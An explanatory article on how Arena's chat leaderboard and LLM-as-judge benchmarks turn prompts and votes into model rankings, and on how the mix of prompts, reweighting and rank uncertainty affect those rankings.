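# Representativeness of prompts in chat leaderboards and judge benchmarks

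## How chat leaderboards and judge benchmarks turn prompts into rankings

A chat leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by how much people like their answers. A prompt is the text a person types to a model. On Arena, the best-known chat leaderboard, visitors to a website type the prompts and vote on the answers. In a judge benchmark, the designers fix a list of prompts in advance, and another AI model assesses the answers.

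Older tests of language models have an answer key, like a multiple-choice exam. Many requests to chatbots, such as for a cover letter or a plan for a weekend in Lisbon, have no single right answer, so leaderboards and judge benchmarks collect judgments of responses to many prompts and combine them into a ranking. The ranking can depend on which prompts are included. A model that writes good code but dull stories will tend to rank higher when many of the prompts ask for code.

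Researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research collective LMSYS. It moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and in 2025 the team formed a company called LMArena (Maginative, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). The company shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users. Its oldest leaderboard, the text leaderboard, covers ordinary typed chat. It now also runs separate rankings for images, video, web design and other tasks.

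### A battle on Arena

Arena calls each blind comparison a battle. The visitor types a prompt into an empty text box, with no suggestions from the operators. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the platform, argued that this freedom would bring in a diverse set of requests. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side, without the models' names. The visitor can vote at once or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The four voting options are the left answer, the right answer, "tie" and "both bad". *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that visitors chose "tie" or "both bad" 27.5% of the time.

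After the vote, the site reveals the models' names. It then draws two new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but Arena's *FAQ* states that those votes don't count toward the ranking.

Arena also excludes some votes from anonymous battles. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it tightened two filters in July 2025. One limits how often the most repeated prompts can count, and removes around 10% of all votes. The other removes conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, which make up less than 4%. These filters protect the ranking from noise, but they also change which prompts it is based on.

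A larger change came on 12 May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from battles in its direct mode, where a visitor picks one model and talks to it. Since March 2026 the company has turned 10% of those sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena reported that these battles include earlier conversation and lean towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following. The company corrected the scores for two biases it found in the new votes: a preference for the left-hand answer, and an advantage for models from the same company as the model already in the conversation. Neither correction restores the earlier mix of requests, so a model's score could change that spring even if the model and the voters' tastes stayed the same.

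### From votes to scores

Raw win rates would make a poor ranking, because a model that happens to meet weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired contests, which gives every AI model one strength number. It replaced an earlier version that used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

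P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as *a* becomes stronger relative to its opponent. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, which are those with the smallest total penalty. Each vote's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the actual outcome, so a confident wrong prediction adds a large penalty. Because a model's strength depends on all its results together, two models' scores can be compared even if the models have rarely met.

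For publication, the strengths go onto a more familiar scale. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* gives the score as 400 times the coefficient plus 1000. On the chess convention, which uses powers of 10 in place of powers of e, the formula for two published scores R is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A 50-point lead then gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)), or about 0.57, so the stronger model wins about 57 of every 100 battles that have a winner.

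Real gaps near the top are smaller than that. On 22 October 2026, first place had a score of 1517.2 and 27th place had 1479.9, according to the copy of the scores in LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. That 37-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. The 9th-place model led the 18th-place model by about 8 points, or a win rate of 51%. When scores are this close, anything that changes a model's score by a few points can move it several places.

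Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score. Beside each model's rank, it also prints a rank spread, which gives the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. In October, the intervals of the top two models overlapped. The intervals account for random variation in the votes Arena collects, but not for how the scores would differ if other users had sent other requests.

Arena's weighting of battles has the same limit. The site draws some pairs of models more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weighted each battle in inverse proportion to the probability of drawing that pair. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes the resulting scores as unbiased whatever those probabilities are. That is true for the choice of models, but the weights contain no term for the prompt, so a kind of request that visitors type twice as often supplies about twice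 as many votes.

### A run of a judge benchmark

Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it puts a model on the leaderboard. Gathering votes takes time, so a developer cannot hold a public vote whenever they want to compare this week's version of a model with last week's. Judge benchmarks let developers make these comparisons without a public vote.

In the common design, the developer runs the new model on a fixed list of prompts and stores its answers. The benchmark holds answers to the same prompts from a baseline model, which is the same for every model tested. A third model, the judge, reads each prompt with both answers and decides which is better. The new model's score is its win rate against the baseline, with a tie usually counted as half a win. Suppose a list has 500 prompts, and the judge prefers the new model on 270 and declares 40 ties. The win rate is (270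 + 20) / 500, or 58%. Each prompt counts for 0.2 percentage points, however common or rare its subject is in real life.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of AI judges. When the researchers swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. To reduce this order effect, they propose asking the judge twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if it prefers the same answer both times. They also padded answers with repeated list items. Two weaker judges preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. On ordinary pairs of answers, GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

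Four judge benchmarks come up again and again in the literature:

- MT-Bench, from the same paper by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-part questions that the researchers wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as mathematics, role-play and coding.
- AlpacaEval, which researchers at Stanford released in 2023, compares a model with a baseline on 805 mostly short instructions.
- WildBench, a 2024 benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, uses 1,024 tasks from logs of real conversations with a chatbot.
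- Arena-Hard, which members of the Arena team built in 2024, uses 500 prompts that an automated procedure picked from Arena's traffic for their difficulty.

Whoever compiles a fixed list of prompts decides how much each kind of request counts. Zheng and colleagues wanted MT-Bench questions to cover common uses and be hard enough to tell models apart. They chose to give role-play and mathematics an eighth of the benchmark each, whatever their shares of real use. WildBench and Arena-Hard start from requests that people really made, but they still need a rule for selecting a few hundred prompts from a large log.

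### Style control

People and AI judges both tend to reward long, neatly formatted answers. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes style control, a correction that Arena's team introduced in August 2024. The exponent in the Bradley-Terry formula had contained only the two models' strengths. Style control adds the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, each with its own coefficient. If longer answers win more often across all battles, the fit attributes part of a wordy model's wins to length, and the model's estimated strength is lower.

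The team measured the length difference between two answers by dividing the difference in tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) by the total for both answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens score about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens score 0.33. Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

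Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method uses past votes rather than an experiment, so if better answers also tend to be longer, the correction may remove some real quality along with the padding. Arena now shows the style-controlled text ranking by default, and the October 2026 scores quoted earlier are also style-controlled. Strictly speaking, a gap between two of these scores predicts the win rate for answers of matching length and formatting. Style control does not change which prompts enter the calculation.

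### Prompts, people and judges

The *prompt mix* of a set of prompts is the share of each kind of request in it, by topic, language, difficulty or any other feature. A *target population* is all the requests that somebody wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all messages that consumers send to chatbots, or all coding requests. A set of prompts is *representative* of a target population if it has the same prompt mix, so the term is meaningful only when the population is named. For example, a set in which a third of the prompts concern programming might represent a software company's requests well but those of secondary-school pupils badly.

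Who writes the prompts, what the prompts are about, and who judges the answers are three separate questions, but discussions of leaderboards often conflate them. On Arena's text leaderboard, the same visitor writes the prompt and judges the answers, so the three are easy to treat as one question about "users". Until March 2026, many votes in Arena's video rankings came through the chat service Discord, where people could vote on videos that someone else had requested, and Arena kept a separate table for votes by the prompts' authors. In judge benchmarks, people write the prompts and a machine judges the answers.

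Who sends the prompts, what they ask for, and how the answers are judged are separate questions, and evidence on one settles little about the others. The 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human voters is evidence about the judge. Even if a judge agreed with people on every prompt, the benchmark could still rest on an odd selection of prompts. Who sends prompts and what they ask for are less sharply distinct, but a programmer may still want a recipe. Representativeness, as defined here, concerns the prompts and the people who send them. Bias in the judge, human or machine, is a different problem with its own remedies, such as style control.

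A leaderboard or benchmark could reasonably aim to represent any of several populations. Consumer chat includes whatever the general public types into a chatbot, such as homework, health worries and idle questions. Professional work is narrower, and an employer choosing a model for lawyers or accountants would want a ranking based on the requests those people make. Developer traffic combines programmers' own questions with the requests their software sends to models automatically, often with long instructions that no visitor would type into a chat box. A fourth option is to weight prompts by language, which requires deciding whether to count everyone who speaks each language or only those who already use chatbots in it. These populations overlap, but their prompt mixes differ, so no single unweighted set of prompts can represent them all.

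The choice matters because many people read Arena's scores as more than a record of what its visitors liked. When a new version of ChatGPT's model reached second place in March 2025, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison took the ranking as a sign that the update was worth knowing about. Maginative reported that developers, including OpenAI, have tested models on the site before release, and Jung and colleagues say leaderboards influence which models organisations deploy and what the public thinks of them. Other researchers treat the site as a measure of alignment, the fit between an AI system's behaviour and what people want. Chang, Piff and colleagues, in conference slides for *EigenBench*, listed Chatbot Arena among existing alignment benchmarks, beside tests of ethical judgement. That is a broad reading of a vote on which of two answers someone preferred. Since October 2026,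 Arena has published a separate Alignment Index, which uses 90,000 sessions with AI agents to check for failures such as deleting files without permission.

Arena's operators have encouraged the wider interpretation. Chiang and colleagues present the platform as a measure of alignment with human preferences and say its prompts accurately reflect real-world use. In an introductory post, Arena likewise says the ranking is based on how people actually use AI. In its *FAQ*, the company tells visitors that the leaderboard becomes more "representative" the more they vote, but does not say which population it would represent. More votes make the scores more precise, but they don't change the mix of prompts if they come from the same kinds of visitors with the same kinds of requests.

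## Theory: when the prompt mix changes the order of models

The effect of the prompt mix on a contest between two models follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose every prompt belongs to exactly one slice, a subset of prompts that share a feature such as topic or language. Let p_s be the share of prompts in slice s, and let w_s be model A's win rate against model B in that slice, with a tie counting as half a win. In 1,000 battles, slice s supplies 1,000 × p_s battles, and A wins a fraction w_s of them. Adding up A's wins across all slices and dividing by 1,000 gives its overall win rate:

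W = Σ p_s × w_s

The overall win rate is therefore an average of the slice win rates, weighted by the prompt mix.

### A reversal in numbers

In an invented example, model A beats model B on 65% of coding prompts and on 46% of all other prompts. If coding makes up a share c of the prompts, then

W = 0.65c + 0.46(1 − c) = 0.46 + 0.19c

A is ahead when W is above 0.5, which requires c to be above 0.04 / 0.19, or about 21%. The last column below shows each win rate as a gap on Arena's scale.

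| Coding share | A's overall win rate | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.7% | A leads by about 12 points |
| 21% | 50% | Level |
| 4.2% | 46.8% | A trails by about 22 points |

The win rates are invented, but the programming shares are realistic. Jung and colleagues put programming at about 30% of Arena's prompts, while in logs of ordinary ChatGPT use, the share is about 4.2%. A loses 34 points when the share drops from the higher figure to the lower one, nearly as much as the 37 points that separated first place from 27th on Arena in October 2026.

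The swing equals the change in coding's share times the difference between the two win rates. Here that is 0.258 × 19 percentage points, or 4.9 percentage points. In a close contest, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of score. Because the two factors are multiplied, even a large change in the mix has little effect if one model's win rate against the other is about the same on every kind of prompt.

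### When the mix cannot change the order

Model A's overall win rate against model B is a weighted average of its win rates on each slice of prompts, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. If A wins more than half of the battles in every slice, it wins overall under any mix, and the mix affects only the size of its lead. The two models can swap places only if each wins on some slices.

Even then, a change in the mix may not be large enough to change the order. If A won 52% of coding prompts instead of 65%, coding would have to make up two-thirds of all prompts before A took the lead. B would be ahead whether coding's share was 30% or 4.2%.

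Different models often win on different subsets of prompts. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted test questions by subject and found that 29.5% of model pairs swapped order between science and "Art & Sports". *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) kept the same questions in each benchmark but weighted them differently, which moved some models by five places. Reanalyses of Arena's votes have also found reversals.

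On a leaderboard with many models, the order of A and B also depends on how each does against the other models. If A is stronger than B in every slice, it still ranks higher whatever the mix, provided that the Bradley-Terry formula is accurate within each slice and all models face the same opponents on the same mix of prompts. This is because A then beats each opponent more often than B does. In practice, the formula is only approximate. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that contests between models from the same lab were more lopsided than their scores implied, even after the researchers fitted separate scores for 20 topics.

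It matters more that all models face the same mix. Suppose, in another invented case, that A wins 70% of its coding battles and 50% of the rest, while B wins 65% and 45% against the same opponents. If coding makes up 10% of A's battles and 80% of B's, A's overall win rate is 52% and B's is 61%, even though B is worse at both kinds of task. This is called Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) explains that it arises because an overall rate depends on the ratio of cases each candidate faced, which can differ between candidates.

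Arena's visitors don't know which models will answer, so models active in the same weeks receive roughly the same mix of prompts, but models active in different months may not. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this problem with four models and two tasks. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on one task, but only a 20% chance on the other. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from B's better task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the other. When all four models stayed active, the scores reflected both sets of battles. When D retired halfway through, B kept its early wins over D and didn't face it in the later battles, when D's stronger task was more common. The final order changed completely, with B and C ranked too high and A and D too low.

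### Strengths that depend on the prompt

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a single strength for all prompts. A contextual Bradley-Terry model lets that strength vary with features of the prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, write the strength of model i as

θ_i(x) = b_0i + x·b_i

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the prompt. It might contain the prompt's length, or a 1 or 0 for each category tag. The number b_0i is model i's strength when every feature is zero, and b_i lists the effect of each feature on that strength. The product x·b_i is the sum of each feature multiplied by its effect. The usual formula, in powers of e, then gives the win probability for a particular prompt from the two strengths, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x).

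In the coding example, x has one entry, which is 1 for a coding prompt and 0 for any other. A wins 46% of the time on other prompts, so b_0A − b_0B is −0.16. A wins 65% of the time on coding prompts, which corresponds to a total difference of 0.62, so the coding feature adds 0.78 to A's strength relative to B's. With a continuous feature such as length, each model's strength plotted against that feature is a straight line, and two models swap places where their lines cross.

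The formula assumes that the effects of different features add up. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. They trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to estimate the strength of each of 130 AI models on a given prompt. To rank the models for a set of prompts, they predicted every pair's win probability on each prompt, averaged those probabilities over the set, and fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the averages.

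Averaging the strengths directly would be simpler, but it can put the wrong model first, because a large lead on a few prompts raises the average strength far more than it raises the number of wins. Suppose A is 600 points stronger than B on a tenth of prompts and 50 points weaker on the rest. A's average lead is 60 − 45 = 15 points, but it wins about 97% of battles on the first group and 43% on the second, or 48% overall.

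### Why ranks need their own confidence sets

Studying slices separately leaves fewer votes for each comparison, so chance affects the order more. A model's rank is one plus the number of stronger models. Where several models are close together, a tiny change in one model's strength can move it several places, while a model far ahead of the others can gain or lose many points and stay first. A confidence interval for a model's strength therefore doesn't directly give one for its rank.

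Comparing the confidence intervals of individual models by eye can miss real differences or suggest false ones. If two scores have independent errors and each has a margin of error of 5 points, the margin for their difference is about 7 points. A gap of 8 points is then statistically significant even though the two intervals overlap. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 95% level would still produce about two false differences on average.

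Avelar Menendez and colleagues construct intervals for the differences between every pair of models, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together 95% of the time. For each model, they then count the rivals that are clearly stronger and those that are clearly weaker. With ten models, one that has two clearly stronger rivals and five clearly weaker ones could rank anywhere from third to fifth.

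They applied the method to five models in an older set of about 55,000 Arena votes, using prompt length as the only feature. For prompts of up to about 240 tokens, one version of GPT-4 was clearly first. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model could have ranked anywhere from first to fifth, so the votes don't support the order given by the fitted strengths.

Another common method, the bootstrap, resamples the data many times and records the models' ranks each time. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), when some models were exactly tied, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests.

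Even a valid rank interval usually covers only one source of uncertainty. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how likely each model is to take each place on a fresh draw of tasks, and warns that sorting models by score creates a selection effect because the winner's score is partly luck. Neuhof and Benjamini predict a model's rank on an untested task. Both methods assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they don't account for a different prompt mix, and neither do Arena's own intervals.

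### Reweighting and its price

Reweighting uses existing votes to estimate the ranking under another mix. If a slice makes up a share p_s of the data and q_s of the target population, each of its votes gets the weight q_s / p_s. Lowering coding's share from 30% to 4.2% means counting each coding vote as 0.14 of a vote and every other vote as 1.37. Survey researchers call this method post-stratification and have long used it to correct samples with, for example, too many older people. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight their own slices of Arena's data, and Arena has published a reweighted table of its own.

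The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted votes can dominate the result. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to Meta's survey-weighting software, measure the loss with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted votes that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each vote. Out of n votes, slice s holds n × p_s, each with weight q_s / p_s. The weights therefore add up to n, and their squares add up to n × Σ (q_s² / p_s). Dividing n_eff by n gives the fraction of votes that remains:

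effective fraction = 1 / Σ (q_s² / p_s)

For the coding example, the sum is 0.042² / 0.30 + 0.958² / 0.70, or about 1.32, so 100,000 reweighted votes are about as informative as 76,000 unweighted ones. Confidence intervals widen by about 15%. The loss is modest because most of the weight moves to a slice that was already large.

Raising the weight of a small slice reduces precision far more. If a slice has 5.5% of the votes and the target population gives it half, the sum is 0.5² / 0.055 + 0.5² / 0.945, or about 4.8. The effective number of votes falls to 21% of the actual number, and intervals become more than twice as wide. *Importance Sampling* (2015) uses the same quantity for computer simulations and relates it to the chi-square divergence, which measures how far a target distribution is from the one that supplied the sample. Kish's formula assumes that weights are unrelated to outcomes,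 so it is only a rough guide to a leaderboard's precision.

### What reweighting cannot repair

Weighting can't make up for a part of the population that is missing from the data. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey of North America that reaches only people in the United States, whose answers can't represent Canadians however they are weighted. In the same way, votes on visitors' prompts can't represent the automated part of developer traffic.

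Rare slices are nearly as difficult. Frick and colleagues report that questions about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such questions, which would take around a million votes overall to collect. Their trained model can produce rankings for rare requests without that many votes by applying what it learned from other prompts, but those rankings are predictions backed by few direct votes.

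The weighted-average formula also requires each prompt to belong to only one slice, but Arena's categories overlap. One prompt in its data, which asks for brand names combining Lego with writing a CV, is tagged for domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy. If an analyst treats every tag as a slice, the shares add up to more than 100%. Treating each combination of tags as a slice avoids this, but ten yes-or-no tags make 1,024 possible combinations, and many would contain few votes or none.

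A method called raking avoids such tiny groups. It adjusts the weights to match the target shares for one feature, then the next, and repeats until all the shares match. This requires only the overall share of each feature, such as 20% Spanish and 10% coding. The share of Spanish coding questions can still be wrong, because raking matches each feature separately.

The hardest problem is that users and their requests differ within a slice. Reweighting works only if the target population would give the same win rate in each slice as Arena's visitors did. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on simulated consumer surveys, makes the general point that reweighted estimates stay biased when people with the same recorded features respond differently in the sampled and target populations.

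In the coding example, reweighting to a 4.2% coding share puts almost all the weight on A's 46% win rate for non-coding prompts. Suppose that ordinary users ask different non-coding questions from those in the sample, and would prefer A 51% of the time on them. A's true win rate among these users would then be 51.6% across all prompts, but reweighting would give 46.8%. The unweighted figure of 51.7% would be almost exactly right by coincidence.

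Dividing the prompts more finely reduces this problem but makes the estimates less precise. Jung and colleagues divided Arena's prompts into 100 to 600 topics and found that the probability of two models' results overlapping rose almost in proportion to the number of topics. They settled on 400. Using 20 topics leaves a larger sample in each, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* cautions that prompts still vary within each topic.

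Differences between people are harder to correct because the data often don't show who voted. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Arena votes it analysed carry no voter identity, and that one person may have cast several. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) studied 115 active users whose votes could be identified. The rank correlation between a user's own Elo ranking and the overall one averaged 0.43, ranging from −0.32 to 0.90. Some of that spread must be noise, since each ranking rests on one person's votes. If the rest reflects real disagreement, a ranking based on a perfect prompt mix would still only average conflicting tastes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that there may then be no single measure of quality that explains what people prefer.

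### Representative or discriminating

A representative set of prompts can be an inefficient test. Many real requests are easy enough that every leading model handles them well, so the answers reveal little about which model is better. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty of prompts from 3,000 Arena battles and found that draws were about 37% more likely on prompts with the lowest rating. But voters sometimes pick a winner even when there is little to compare. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles.

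Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones. If half the prompts are easy, A's overall win rate falls to 55%, and its lead shrinks from about 70 Elo points to 35. Easy prompts of this kind can't reverse the order of the two models, but they halve A's margin over 50%, so it takes roughly four times as many votes to establish that A is better.

Designers of a judge benchmark with a few hundred prompts therefore have good reason to favour *discriminating* prompts, those that separate strong models from weak ones. Research on tests with answer keys shows which questions do this best. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses item response theory, a statistical framework from educational testing. Under this theory, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) likewise found that very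 easy and very hard questions tend to separate models least. The most discriminating questions change as models improve. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found that many of 1,000 questions it examined from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro no longer challenged models released after June 2024.

That paper measures a question's discrimination by correlating models' scores on it with their total scores on all the other questions. This helps find faulty questions, but the result depends on the other questions in the set. In a benchmark with 90 coding prompts and 10 poetry prompts, the total mostly measures coding. A good poetry prompt might appear to discriminate poorly because the models that are best at poetry are not the best at coding. A designer who removed prompts with low correlations could make the benchmark more precise but less representative.

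A discriminating set also measures something different from a representative one. For people who send easy prompts half the time, A's correct win rate is 55%, and the 60% from hard prompts overstates how often they would notice its advantage. If hard prompts contain a larger share of coding or mathematics, selecting them can change the order of the models as well as the gaps between them.

Designers can partly combine the two aims. They can choose difficult prompts more often, record each prompt's chance of selection, and weight the results by the inverse of that chance, as survey researchers do when they oversample a group. This works only if every kind of prompt had some chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for a filter that removes all the easy prompts.

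## Counts of arena traffic: who submits prompts and what they ask

Reweighting Arena's votes to match another population requires knowing Arena's own prompt mix, which is hard to determine. Several teams have counted the site's prompts. Two of them started from the same 135,634 votes, but one classified 13% of the English prompts as programming, while the other classified about 30% of all prompts that way. Even less is known about who wrote the prompts.

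### The visitors

Arena is free and open to anyone with a web browser, and in its early years visitors didn't have to register. Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, noted that people could come and go as they liked, and contrasted this with the preference data that AI companies pay for, where the buyer controls who judges and what instructions they get.

The site now offers free accounts. By December 2025 half of its users were logged in and a quarter worked in software, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, the notes to an interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. The notes do not explain how either figure was measured. Arena does not appear to have published a survey of its users' ages, countries or occupations, so any precise demographic breakdown is suspect.

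Its size is better documented. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes. Two years later, the company's press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, reported 60 million conversations a month and users in 150 countries, though a count of countries doesn't show how many users live in each. At the end of June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 700 million conversations in total. The interview notes from December 2025 gave a total of 250 million, so well over half of all conversations on the site took place in the first half of 2026. The detailed topic counts all use older data.

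Visitors choose to come to a site for comparing chatbots, and then choose whether to vote. Only prompts that get a vote affect the ranking. Arena reported 82 million votes in June 2026, or about one for every eight or nine conversations. This ratio is rough because published vote totals don't agree. On the same day as Arena's report, Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the number of side-by-side evaluations at just over 10 million. The totals may cover different parts of the site.

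Chiang and colleagues also saw votes jump whenever they added models or updated the leaderboard. In spring 2024, a model of unannounced origin called gpt2-chatbot appeared on the site, and LMSYS told Lambert that it brought in five to ten times the usual number of votes. People who come to try out a new model probably type different prompts from people who need help with a task such as writing a letter.

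Some visitors also vote far more than others. The average in January 2024 was 2.7 votes per user, but when Chiang and colleagues tested a method for spotting abnormal voters, they selected 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each as a comparison group. The abnormal users included people who typed "hi" a hundred times. Outsiders can link the votes that Arena released for 2025 within a session but not across sessions, so they can't tell how much of the prompt mix comes from a few frequent users.

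Researchers have mostly filled this gap with educated guesses. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economics paper that uses Arena's votes, likewise describes a specialised crowd of researchers, engineers and early adopters. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither rests on a survey. When Chiang and colleagues wrote, fewer than 100,000 people had ever voted on Arena. The site now has 10 million monthly users, and presumably many of them just want free access to good models.

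The operators can also influence what visitors type. In 2024 the text box had no suggestions. Arena's home page has since offered newcomers six ideas, all software projects: a landing page, a dashboard, a browser game, a full web application, an online shop, and code made from an uploaded design. These suggestions may feed the web-design rankings more than the text leaderboard, but they encourage software prompts over other kinds.

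### Six hundred small topics

Chiang and colleagues made the first large count of topics to check whether Arena's prompts resembled real-world use. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compressed each list to five numbers. A clustering algorithm then identified dense groups of at least 32 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo named each group based on ten of its prompts.

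The procedure found 600 clusters. The largest, on writing poetry, held about 1% of the prompts, and most of the others held less than 0.5%. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the prompts covered a diverse, long-tailed range of subjects. Lambert's list of the biggest clusters includes pet care, cooking, sports, film reviews and vehicle fleet management.

A collection can consist entirely of small clusters and still lean heavily towards one subject. Suppose all 600 clusters were the same size and 180 of them concerned programming. Each would hold 0.17% of the prompts, but programming would account for 30%. In the real data, the algorithm similarly made separate clusters for Python games (0.2%), basic Python (0.2%), database queries (0.2%) and running several processes at once in C or C++ (0.3%). Poetry stayed closer to a single cluster, which helps explain why it ranked first.

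The size of the largest cluster therefore depends on how finely the method divides the prompts. A coarser setting would have merged the Python clusters and made the largest group bigger. Jung and colleagues had to set the number of clusters, 400, in advance, so the average cluster would hold 0.25% of the prompts regardless of what people asked.

The 600 clusters are good evidence that the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, and few everyday subjects seem to be missing altogether. That range has some value because reweighting can't create votes on requests that nobody makes. However, the clusters are poor evidence of balance and no evidence that the prompts match real-world use, since Chiang and colleagues had no count of real-world use to compare them with.

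### How much of it is programming

Jung and colleagues took more care over the larger groupings. An AI model first wrote a short English description of each prompt, so that the clusters would reflect what people wanted rather than their wording or language. After forming the 400 clusters, the team asked a stronger model to propose broader categories, then corrected the proposals by hand, adding 10% of the categories and moving 13% of the clusters. The final hierarchy has eight top-level categories and 53 mid-level ones.

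According to the paper's text, about 30% of all prompts concern programming and software development, but the caption to the chart of topics applies the same figure to the broader "developer- and AI-related topics". The top-level categories include software development, infrastructure, and data, AI and machine learning, the last of which has a subdivision for choosing between language models. If the 30% covers all of these, as the caption implies, the share for programming alone must be lower. For example, the 30% might include a question about which chatbot is best for learning Spanish.

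Caoui sorted the English half of the same votes by topic and got a much smaller share for coding, 13.1%. An AI model assigned each battle one topic from a scheme that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT conversations. Information seeking made up 40.5% of the battles, practical guidance 19.0%, writing 14.1%, and mathematics 4.1%.

The restriction to English can't account for much of the difference. English made up 52.5% of the votes, so programming would have to make up almost half of the prompts in other languages for the overall share to reach 30%. A more likely explanation is that the two schemes classify some prompts differently. A question about what a particular database is good for counts as seeking information under Caoui's scheme, but would probably fall in a software cluster under the other.

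Arena's own tags give a result near the higher figure. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* adapts a US government list of occupations into 23 fields and uses an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assign each prompt to every field that applies. Software and IT services got about 28%, writing and language about 25%, and the sciences about 17%. These shares can't be added together because one prompt can carry several tags. A request to polish an app's documentation could count under both software and writing, which may partly explain why writing's share is so much larger here than in Caoui's count.

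An earlier figure falls in between. In conference slides from 2024, Chiang and colleagues put 280,000 of 1.5 million votes in Arena's coding category.

| Count | Prompts covered | Sorting method | Programming share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 1.5 million votes, to 2024 | Arena's coding category | 19% |
| Caoui | English, June–August 2024 | One topic per battle | 14.0% |
| Caoui | English, April–July 2025 | One topic per battle | 13.1% |
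| Jung and colleagues | All languages, April–July 2025 | 400 clusters, grouped into categories | About 30%, perhaps including AI topics |
| LMArena | All prompts, late 2025 | Overlapping occupational tags | About 28% |

"About 30%" is reasonable for prompts with some connection to software, and 13% for requests whose main purpose is code. The choice of figure doesn't affect Arena's ranking, because Arena counts votes without using topic labels. It does affect comparisons with other populations and any reweighting of the votes. If the target is 4.2% coding, as in ChatGPT's logs, a coding vote counts as 0.14 of a vote when Arena's share is 30%, and as 0.32 when it is 13.1%. Both shares need to come from the same classification scheme, which favors Caoui's count because it uses OpenAI's scheme.

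The occupational tags classify the subject of a prompt and don't show the job of the person who typed it. A law student's homework and a judge's query would both count under legal and government. LMArena separately tags about 5.5% of prompts as "expert". An AI model assigns this tag when the wording appears to reflect the reasoning of someone with deep knowledge of the field. One of the company's examples describes a railway accident and asks for the communication problems and biases involved, which reads a lot like a coursework question.

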